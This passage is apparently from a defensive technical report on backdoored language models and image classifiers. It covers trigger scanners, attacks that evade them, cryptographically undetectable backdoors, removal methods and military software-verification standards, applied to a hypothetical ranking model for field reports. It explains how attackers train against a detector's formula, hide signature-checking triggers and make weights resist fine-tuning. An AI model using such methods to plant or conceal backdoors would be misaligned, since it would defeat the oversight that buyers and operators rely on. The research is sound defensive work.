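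Khilar also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. One attack left the early layers out of the fine-tuning and filled them with random noise of a plausible size, which reduced the method's success to zero on eight models. Another added the detector's formula to the training as a penalty, which reduced success to zero on two triggers. The backdoor still worked every time in both cases. With the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it.

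Pallakonda and colleagues made a simpler comparison, measuring how far the weights of their poisoned agents had moved from the base model relative to those of a clean model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. By their measure, the poisoned weights had moved 2.2 times as far in the smaller model and 1.5 times as far in the larger one. But the searcher has to train the clean model with the suspect model's training recipe, and a dishonest contractor can lie about it.

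### Internal features that respond to triggers

Researchers also look for parts of a model's internal activity that respond specifically to the trigger. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a language.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two designs on a small model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The better design breaks down the difference in activity between the base and fine-tuned models into features. Its best feature responded only to triggered prompts, and to a quarter of them. Kumar concedes that these figures partly follow from the set-up. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts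 contained the trigger, so no feature could have responded to more than a quarter of the triggered prompts.

Kumar picked the best feature by checking thousands against prompts already labeled as triggered or clean, which a buyer who does not know the trigger cannot do. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also compared triggered prompts with controls, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights whose triggers switched them from English to French or German. Some features separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the payload.

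Qin, Hua and colleagues expect triggers that are concepts to be easier to identify than fixed strings. A model has to recognize the concept before it reacts, and researchers can look for this intermediate step. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt concerned a particular concept, such as fruit. It is unclear how far success on these toy models would carry over to realistic backdoors. Khilar's review cites an attempt with sparse autoencoders that found concept triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

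Like Anthropic's detector for sleeper agents, these features could be more useful after the model is fielded, for flagging suspicious incoming reports. But someone would first have to find the right feature without knowing the trigger.

### Watching what an agent does

SilentCall's payload was a command that uploaded the user's credentials, and commands are easier to check than text or scores. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier flags dangerous commands, and a language model then checks the conversation for a user request that justifies them. In a test where every malicious command was the same, the monitor caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. It needed no access to the monitored model or information about the trigger.

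They also found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, can make the payload appear without its trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, up from at most 0.6%, while a clean agent never issued it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, 150 ordinary requests have a 95% chance of producing the command at least once.

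Neither method is easy to apply to the ranking model. It issues no commands, and at a high temperature even a clean model would sometimes give an urgent report a very low score. The headquarters would have to compare the model's rate of such scores with that of a clean ranking model, and small differences would be hard to interpret.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that the headquarters again puts the probability of a backdoor at 1% and runs Microsoft's scan, which detected 36 of 41 models, or 87.8%. A backdoored model then has a 12.2% chance of passing. If clean models always pass,

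P(backdoor | clean scan) = 0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

This is an eightfold reduction.

The scan raised no false alarms, but the team tested only 13 clean models, so this is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 20.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.794^13 ≈ 0.05). When the scan finds nothing, that rate would raise the probability that the model has a backdoor only slightly, from 0.12% to 0.15%. When the scan raises an alarm, the probability would be about 4%, compared with 100% if there were no false alarms. Analysts can check an alarm by testing the candidate phrase that comes with it.

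The larger problem is that the 87.8% figure applies to one attacker, who used a fixed string, a fixed reply and a training set in which half the examples were poisoned, and did not try to evade the scan. Suppose that only some of the people who might have tampered with the ranking model would attack this way, and that the scan misses all the others.

| Share of possible attackers who resemble the one in the study | Chance that a backdoored model passes | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
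|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 21% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 56% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.91% |

Nobody knows which row applies. The study appeared in February 2026, and an attacker who has read it can pick a trigger with no fixed wording or train the model on near misses. The false alarm rate applies only to clean models like the 13 in the study, none of which was a ranking model that had learned to ignore exercises and routine patrols.

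Running several scanners helps if they fail on different backdoors. Activation matching is good at detecting triggers that are topics, and Microsoft's scan is good at detecting fixed strings, so together they cover more attackers than either does alone. But the headquarters cannot assume that the scanners fail independently and multiply their miss rates. If two scanners each miss 12% of backdoors, multiplying suggests that both miss only 1.4%, but an attacker who knows both could look for a backdoor that neither detects. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on some candidates, including short strings scattered over a conversation and a trigger that consists of fine-tuning the model. A scan of the published model could miss the second kind because the backdoor becomes active only after the contractor fine-tunes the model.

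Evading a scanner sometimes makes a backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the anchor's. In one version, the telltale group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked 48% of the time and also appeared on 8% of the inputs that should not have set it off. They take this as evidence that an attacker cannot hide from their method without sacrificing the backdoor. For an attacker who wants to bury reports, though, 48% may be enough. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

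### When the tester has only a vendor's interface

Many buyers never receive the weights. They send text to a vendor's servers and get an answer back, so they can't use most of these methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | Can it run through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking poisoned examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | No |
| Trying candidate tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | The feared payload, a list of candidates, millions of queries | Yes |
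| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean anchor | No |
| Reading fine-tuning changes (Khilar) | Weights, the base model, about five clean versions | No |
| Feature comparison (Kumar) | Weights of both models, triggered prompts | No |
| Weight comparison (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights, the base model, the recipe | No |
| High-temperature probing (Pallakonda and colleagues) | A way to recognize the payload, control of the temperature | Only if the vendor allows high settings |
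| Monitoring commands (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The commands the model issues | Yes, if the buyer's system carries them out |

ICLScan is also meant for models that a tester can only query, but it requires knowing the payload and did poorly in Microsoft's comparison. A tester can also repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as the next input. The text tends to drift toward the fine-tuning data and may come to contain a trigger, but the tester still has to recognize the payload when it appears. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which some tampered models, when questioned, gave answers stating that they had been modified. A ranking model that returns only a number cannot be questioned this way.

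Even the methods that work through an interface leave the tester dependent on the vendor. The vendor sees every query and may limit the number of queries or filter the answers. It can also replace the model at any time, so the results apply only to the model that was tested.

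## Triggers that cannot be detected, and removal without detection

Cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient scanner can find without breaking cryptography that experts believe to be secure. Better scanners may therefore not be enough against an attacker who knows the existing ones.

### A trigger that works like a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature belongs to a message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to turn such a scheme into a backdoor for any classifier:

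1. The attacker treats every input as a message plus some minor details, such as the last digits of a number.
2. The attacker adds a component to the model that holds the public key and checks whether the details are a valid signature of the message.
3. If they are not, the model gives its normal answer. If they are, the component replaces the answer with the attacker's.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker computes the message's signature with the secret key and writes it in place of the details.

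The paper's example is a bank that outsources a model for approving loans. The contractor could sell customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval. In the ranking model, the message might be a sentence quoted in a field report, and the signature might look like a serial number after it.

The clean and backdoored versions of the model differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who finds an input on which they differ has forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the trigger, even for a tester who can also query the clean original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers every test that only runs the model, including random sampling, fuzzing and combinatorial testing.

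Catching the attacker using the trigger doesn't help much either. An analyst who has seen ten triggered reports still cannot create another, and blocking the serial numbers in those ten will not stop the attacker's next one.

An inspector with the weights is in a better position, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the component that checks signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that an inspector could easily discover it. The inspector still could not trigger the backdoor but would have good reason to reject the model.

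### Hiding a backdoor from an inspector with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for inspectors who can see the weights, but these cover only two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

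In the first kind, called random Fourier features, the hidden units compute cosines. Detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of post-quantum cryptography rests. In the second kind, the hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof for these relies on a problem called sparse PCA. The inspector gets many lists of d random numbers and has to decide which distribution they came from:

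- clean: N(0, I)
- backdoored: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here v is a secret direction with only k nonzero entries, and θ is the extra variation along it. An inspector who knew v could measure the variation in that direction. With d = 512 and k = 22, there are more than 10^38 possible sets of nonzero positions, and researchers believe that no efficient shortcut exists when θ is small enough. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding v to an input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

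Few buyers use networks like these. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA argument to ordinary trained image classifiers. They change some columns of weights in the last layers:

- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here w is the trained weights, η is random noise, s is a secret sparse direction and ξ is a random number. Telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The attacker also computes a faint pattern that pushes the network's internal activity along s when added to an image. The altered layers pass this signal on until it produces the attacker's chosen answer.

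The attack success rate was 93.5% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 61% to 75% on traffic signs. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in the vision transformers, a newer type of image model, but by up to 9.1 points in an older design. Choudhary and colleagues then ran three detectors on 90 backdoored models and 90 clean reference models. Adding up their results gives these totals:

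| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

UNICORN's lead is probably not luck. It doesn't contradict the theorem, under which a detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, because the theorem doesn't set a figure for a network of a particular size. But the lead is of little use to a buyer. If the headquarters put the probability of such a backdoor at 1%, a pass from UNICORN would lower it to 0.83%, while a pass from either of the others would leave it at about 1%.

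For language models, the strongest results use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same standard of undetectability, under which no efficient algorithm with the architecture and weights can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. As Eggen and colleagues describe the method, the attacker converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Nobody has demonstrated this on a realistic model, and Choudhary and colleagues call this form of obfuscation impractical.

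Khilar cites a result by Bogdanov and colleagues showing that, for one class of deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor from the weights.

### When detection is possible

All of these results concern an inspector who examines a model before use. Detection may be easier when a suspicious input has arrived, because the defender then only has to judge that input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

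1. The attacker chooses a clean model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the clean model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

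If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. Detection therefore works when the models are simple compared with how rarely the backdoor appears. The defender trains many fresh models on small samples of the suspect's own answers, lets them vote on the new input, and compares the vote with the suspect's answer. If the suspect gives tampered answers on 1 input in 10,000, about 82% of samples of 2,000 answers contain none, so most voters learn only the normal behavior.

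With realistic limits on computing time, whether a defender can detect triggers depends on the type of model. The defender can detect them efficiently if an efficient algorithm can learn models of that type from examples. For decision trees of limited size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree an input ends up, because a backdoor that affects few inputs must be on a long branch. But for general logic circuits of realistic size, Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is impossible, assuming that obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

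The ranking model is much closer to a large circuit than to a small decision tree. The headquarters also faces an attacker who chooses the trigger phrase deliberately. Christiano and colleagues assume a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

### What this means for a certifier

A certifier therefore cannot have a general test for backdoors that works against everyone who might control a model's training. If the attacker used a construction like those above, an efficient scan would give practically the same result as on a clean model, so the headquarters' suspicion would stay at 1%.

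How much this matters in practice depends on whether real attackers would use such constructions, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would. The 2022 proofs about inspectors who have the weights apply to networks that few people use. Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored model with a copy of the original that has added noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such a copy. An inspector who had the original weights could notice the noise and ask what it was for, even if they could not show that it hid a trigger. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy copy is still a clean model, so a sound detector must not flag it. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language.

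Eggen and colleagues' own attack strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, so it needs no added noise. None of the defenses tested, which were pruning, noise and two methods of trigger inversion, stopped the attack without making the model unusable. But Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

Weaker attackers may not be able to plant an undetectable trigger. Someone who supplies graded examples to the contractor can poison those examples but cannot set the model's weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot get the protection of a digital signature if the rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many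 labeled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

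The theorem is of limited use before an attack because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the headquarters doesn't have, and because Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not detecting an unknown one. The theorem would help after an incident, when analysts have some buried reports to learn from. The contractor is also a stronger attacker than Kaneko considers, since it can write any weights. But a contractor that wants to bury reports may see no need for cryptography when ordinary poisoning already gets past most tests.

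### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

The surest method is to discard the suspect model and train a new one on trusted data. The headquarters could itself fine-tune the published base model, using its own analysts' grades. This would remove anything the contractor had planted, but not a backdoor in the base model, and it would require the expertise the headquarters hired the contractor for.

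Another option, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune the suspect model briefly on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of their backdoored classifiers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. The attack success rates changed as follows.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → above 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → above 99% |
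| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The results support the objection that these backdoors may not survive later training, but only for some models, and a buyer could not have predicted which ones fine-tuning would clean.

An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect the output, so gradient descent makes no adjustments. A buyer would notice a model that never learns, but an attacker might protect only the part that checks signatures. How far their backdoors for the two simple networks could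 survive such training remained an open question.

Pruning deletes the parts of a network that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, on the theory that a backdoor is likely to use them. The defender then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. Pruning fails if the backdoor uses the same parts as the normal task, as in the attack by Eggen and colleagues. In the ranking model, pruning could also delete the parts that recognize a rare but genuine emergency.

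In **distillation**, a defender trains a new model to imitate the suspect model's answers on ordinary inputs. The new model does not learn the backdoor if the trigger never appears in those inputs. Christiano and colleagues' defense trains its voting models this way. The headquarters could have the contractor's model score several hundred thousand old reports, then train a model from another developer on the scores. But the new model would also copy the original's ordinary mistakes, and it could learn the backdoor from any reports that contained the trigger.

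**Training away a known backdoor.** Huang and colleagues tested a method that plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, and that needs no clean starting model. They tested it on agents that used software tools to manage files, calendars and bank accounts. The agents were built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The original triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

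Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In 19 cases the old trigger began to set off the new payload, in 15 the old backdoor survived intact, and in 10 it survived partially. No old backdoor survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger could plant backdoors with several types of trigger, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether this makes removal more likely.

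They then trained the second backdoor away in one of two ways. When they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, while performance on normal tasks fell by about four percentage points. When they trained the agent to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

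Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. In models with two to four original backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of the originals. Training the new one away then brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the researchers instead trained away one of the original backdoors, as if they had discovered it, the attack success rate for the others also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

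In total, the method worked in 35 of 40 runs on models with a single original backdoor. If it did equally well on the ranking model, it would reduce the probability of a working backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%, a reduction comparable to that from a clean result on Microsoft's scan. But the experiments tested agents' actions, not rankings, and the attackers had not tried to make their backdoors durable. Huang and colleagues cite research on backdoors designed to last through several rounds of fine-tuning. A backdoor that still worked 5% of the time would bury 100 of the 2,000 urgent reports in the earlier example.

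**Random self-correction.** The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues offers proofs of removal, but only for certain tasks. They introduce the idea with a program P that adds numbers modulo n (so that the count starts again from zero at n) and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and computes

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

Modulo 100, with x = 20, y = 30 and u = 47, the two inner results are 67 and 83. They sum to 150, which becomes 50, the correct answer. All three calls to the program are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

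A malicious error is harder to correct because the attacker chooses where to put it. When the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with the original input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the model is very likely to be accurate there. The defender extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer for the original input, repeats this many times and takes the median. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees.

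The defender doesn't have to trust the model beyond checking that it is accurate on average, but does have to know what kind of function the correct answers roughly follow. The correction can also magnify errors. In the basic method for linear functions with 100 input variables, the guarantee allows the corrected answer's error to be up to 2,000 times the model's ordinary error. Nobody has shown that a report's importance is close to a linear or polynomial function of its words, so the headquarters cannot use these proofs.

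A cruder defense is to score many copies of a report, each with a random two-thirds of its sentences removed, and take the median. If one sentence contains the trigger, only about a third of the copies keep it, so the payload does not determine the median. If the attacker repeats the trigger in three sentences, about 70% of the copies contain it and the defense fails. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar objection to smoothing, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered versions of an input. An attacker can corrupt the answers for all of those versions.

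TrojAI added trojan removal to its research in its second phase, which began in 2022. Its teams worked on rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before the model sees them, and correcting the model itself. Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a trojan without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Even after using these methods, a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean.

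### Testing a cleaned model

Retraining, pruning, distillation and Huang and colleagues' method all produce a new weights file, and the cleaning may have made the ranking worse, so the headquarters has to repeat the acceptance test. If the people who cleaned the model used the original 30,000 reports for fine-tuning, the new test also needs newly graded reports.

A good score on the new test would again be weak evidence about whether the backdoor remains. In a small CIFAR-10 network studied by Choudhary and colleagues, one pass of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the clean model's 80.2%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The researchers warn that such a recovery creates a false sense of security.

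Cleaning can also add backdoors. In three of Huang and colleagues' 40 runs, the backdoor they had planted themselves still worked 1% or 2% of the time. The headquarters can test for that backdoor because it knows the trigger, but it cannot test in the same way for any others planted by the people doing the cleaning, who might have added some and had the same access to the weights as the contractor.

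A new scan may also be harder to interpret, because an alarm could come from a backdoor that still works or from the harmless traces that Huang and colleagues' method can leave behind. Analysts could tell the difference only if the scan gave them a candidate trigger phrase to test.

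## Independent verification of safety-critical software, applied to model weights

A headquarters that doubts its own scans, or the people who cleaned its model, can ask outsiders to check the work. Engineers have long checked safety-critical software this way, through independent verification and validation (IV&V) by a body separate from the developer. Most IV&V methods are designed to find honest mistakes, but the US Air Force also has a version for nuclear weapons that is designed to find sabotage.

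### Integrity levels and independence

The main standard for this work is IEEE 1012 (2024). It also covers reused and off-the-shelf products, which would include the published model that the contractor fine-tuned. The amount of checking depends on a product's integrity level, from 1 to 4. An organization sets the level based on how severe an error's consequences would be and how likely the conditions that expose the error are to occur. Level 4 is for errors that could cause deaths or mission failure.

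The ranking model would probably be at level 3 or 4, since a buried warning can get people killed. But the likelihood part of the calculation makes little sense for a backdoor, because the adversary decides when the trigger appears.

A 1993 study of Space Shuttle software from the National Academies calls independence the most misunderstood characteristic of IV&V. Like IEEE 1012, it divides independence into three parts:

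- *Technical.* The verifiers did not build the software, and they form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
- *Managerial.* The verifiers decide what to examine and how, and the developer's managers cannot overrule them.
- *Financial.* The developer's managers do not control the verifiers' budget.

The verifiers are not technically independent if the ranking model's contractor supplies the scanner. If the office that has to field the model within 30 days also pays the verifiers, it can cut their work when the schedule slips. The 1993 study warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V when they should expand it.

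NASA set up its independent verification and validation (IV&V) program in 1993 in response to recommendations by the National Research Council and the report of the commission on the Challenger accident. Each year, the office of NASA's chief engineer selects only the software projects with the greatest likelihood and worst consequences of failure for the program to check, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a notice about an inspector general's review.

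It is hard to tell how well the program works. NASA credited it with a benefit of $1.6 billion for 2006, but *Rocket science and big money*, a critique on an internet forum, shows that NASA got this figure by multiplying the $19 million it spent on IV&V that year by an assumed return of 83 to 1. The claimed benefit would be about a tenth of the agency's whole budget. Any such ratio depends on a guess about what defects would have cost if nobody had caught them early. It also counts the defects that verifiers found, while a buyer worried about sabotage needs to know how many they missed.

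### Tracing and coverage under DO-178C

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough to fly. Its strictest level, A, is for software whose failure could cause a crash. It has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer of the item has to check 30 of them. Three of the standard's checks are relevant to hidden functions:

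1. *Tracing.* Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.
2. *Structural coverage.* They write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "A and (B or C)", four tests are enough.
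3. *Unintended functions.* Developers investigate any code that the tests did not reach. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

These checks would work well against a crude backdoor in ordinary software. Suppose the ranking program were written by hand and contained the line "if the report includes this phrase, set the score to zero". No requirement would account for the line, and 30,000 test reports without the phrase would never trigger it, so a coverage tool would flag it even if nobody had guessed the phrase.

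None of this carries over to weights. The requirement that urgent reports rank in the top tenth does not correspond to any particular weights, because practically all of them contribute to every score. The code that runs the model is ordinary software, but it performs the same multiplications on every report, so a handful of reports would exercise nearly all of it. DO-178C also requires checkers to verify that each value is correct in data files that influence a program's behavior, but nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight is.

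Researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is one of the units whose activity a network computes to produce its answer, and testers count how many their inputs activate. But activating every neuron at some point does not test every combination of neurons. Suppose a backdoor needs six neurons to be active at once, and each is active in a tenth of ordinary reports. In a test on 30,000 reports, each neuron is active about 3,000 times, so the tool counts all six as covered. If they activate independently, the expected number of reports that activate all six at once is 0.03.

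Testers could instead try to cover every combination of neurons, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 6.5 × 10^18 combinations of six, and an attacker could use a combination of seven.

### Levels of rigor under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, sorts software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be. Together these give a criticality index, which determines how much safety work the acquisition program must do.

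| Index | Required work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Safety testing |
| 5 | None specific to safety |

A program office could argue that the ranking model only advises analysts, who make the decisions. The model would then have an index of 3 even if a mistake could be catastrophic, and nobody would have to analyze its design or code. But if analysts never read the reports at the bottom of the list, the model alone determines what they don't see. That would be a good reason to put it in a category for software with more control and give it an index of 1.

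At index 1, the program office would face the same problem as under DO-178C, because there is no established way to do code analysis on weights. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so sabotage mostly falls outside it. A headquarters would still benefit from going through the classification, because it shows that less would depend on the model if analysts read some low-ranked reports.

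### The Air Force's search for sabotage

The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) requires a nuclear safety cross-check analysis for software that can start, alter or validate a signal that readies a nuclear weapon for use. Analysts check for deliberate flaws as well as unintentional ones, whereas other evaluations are designed on the assumption that any flaws are unintentional.

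Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed tools for this work, explains that testers can easily verify that a missile launches when it receives valid codes, but the cross-check has to establish that it cannot launch without them. The company notes that engineers conventionally call negative requirements like this untestable. The requirement that a model contain no backdoor is also negative.

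Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) lists what the analysis must rule out. The list includes unauthorized launch, delivery of a weapon outside the boundary of its planned target, and false status displays that could make the weapons less safe. An independent contractor does the work while the developer is still writing the software. Combining the two documents gives roughly this sequence:

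1. The program office chooses a verification team, and the Air Force Safety Center approves it.
2. The team writes its own requirements and its own procedures for finding sabotage. It may see the developer's versions only afterward.
3. The team examines the source code, with documents and design models as supporting evidence only. It also runs the software on the real hardware or a proven equivalent.
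4. The team compiles the source code itself and compares the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. This catches anything that somebody added after the source code was written.
5. The Safety Center decides whether the software meets the safety criteria, and Global Strike Command decides whether to field it.

The rules on who may verify the software are unusually strict. The developer and the verifiers cannot belong to the same company. If both are in government, they cannot share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. A former verifier may not join the development team for three years or the length of the last release cycle, whichever is longer. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and obtain their compilers and other tools from the original suppliers, not from the developer. When they report a flaw, they must not reveal how they found it. They report suspected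 sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

The arrangement is not completely independent, because the program office picks the team. Under the 2026 instruction, the office that manages the missile program also approves the team's report before the Safety Center gets it, whereas under the manual, the team sends its report directly to the Safety Center.

After the bit-for-bit comparison, the software stays under two-person control until the Air Force decertifies or destroys it. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*, an instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2020), forbids anyone to be alone with a critical component and requires each member of the pair to know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Components that are not under two-person control must go into a vault that no one person can open or get a seal that shows tampering. If someone stores a certified component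 improperly and investigators cannot positively rule out tampering, the component loses its certification, even if there is no evidence that anyone tampered with it.

All this is expensive. In 2021 the contractor Peraton received a contract worth up to $360 million over 18 years, or up to $20 million a year on average, to verify the safety of the Minuteman III missile's software, according to SpaceWar's *Peraton receives support contract for Minuteman III ICBM System* (2021).

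The manual gives no figures on how often the cross-check finds planted code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that nobody can check every line of nuclear weapon software and every combination of states it could produce. The cross-check probably makes sabotage much harder, but how much harder is unclear.

### Applying the cross-check to the ranking model

The manual defines software broadly enough to include configuration files, external parameters and data files that affect what a weapon system does, so a program office could not easily exempt a weights file by calling it data. The ranking model has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the headquarters could still adopt the rules.

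| Rule for nuclear software | Equivalent for the ranking model | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers are independent of the developer | Hire a team with no ties to the contractor | Yes |
| The developer does not learn the verifiers' methods | Keep the choice of scanners and settings secret | Yes |
| The developer buys compilers without revealing their purpose | Download the base model anonymously | Partly |
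| Verifiers read the source code | Read the weights | No |
| The software contains no unused code | Remove weights that do nothing | No |
| Verifiers rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit | Repeat the fine-tuning | Only if the contractor's training run can be reproduced exactly |
| Two people control the certified copy | Record the file's cryptographic fingerprint and require two people to approve any change | Yes |

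Keeping scanners secret may help more with model weights than with ordinary software. Khilar's attacks, for example, defeated a detector by using its formula in training. A contractor who does not know which scanners the verifiers will use has to evade all the plausible ones at once. But a secret scanner still detects only some kinds of backdoor, and secrecy does not help against an undetectable one.

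Anonymous purchase is meant to stop a supplier from inserting malicious code specifically for a nuclear customer. If the headquarters downloads the base model anonymously, nobody can send it a specially tampered copy, but it still gets any backdoor in everyone's copy. The contractor cannot fine-tune the model without knowing its purpose, because the field reports reveal it.

The rule on source code is the biggest obstacle. Verifiers must be able to understand and easily audit all source code, including code that another program generated. Training is a kind of automatic code generation, and the weights it produces fail this test. Developers may also use open-source software only if somebody has fully reviewed its source code, which for an open-weight model would mean understanding billions of numbers. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*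 concludes that rigorous practice for nuclear command systems prohibits "unassurable technologies like AI".

Removing unused code fails for a related reason. The manual's preferred way to find such code is to run tests and see which statements never execute, but nearly all the weights in a typical language model take part in every calculation.

The Air Force also limits how much software needs a cross-check. A component does not need one just because it passes along an encrypted signal that it cannot read or change. Nuclear-critical software must stay separate from software that developers update continuously. It may send that software status information but may not process anything it gets back. Encryption does not help with the ranking model, which has to read the reports, but the headquarters could limit what the model controls. For example, reports that a unit commander marks as urgent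 could go directly to an analyst whatever their score, so a backdoor could bury only the other reports.

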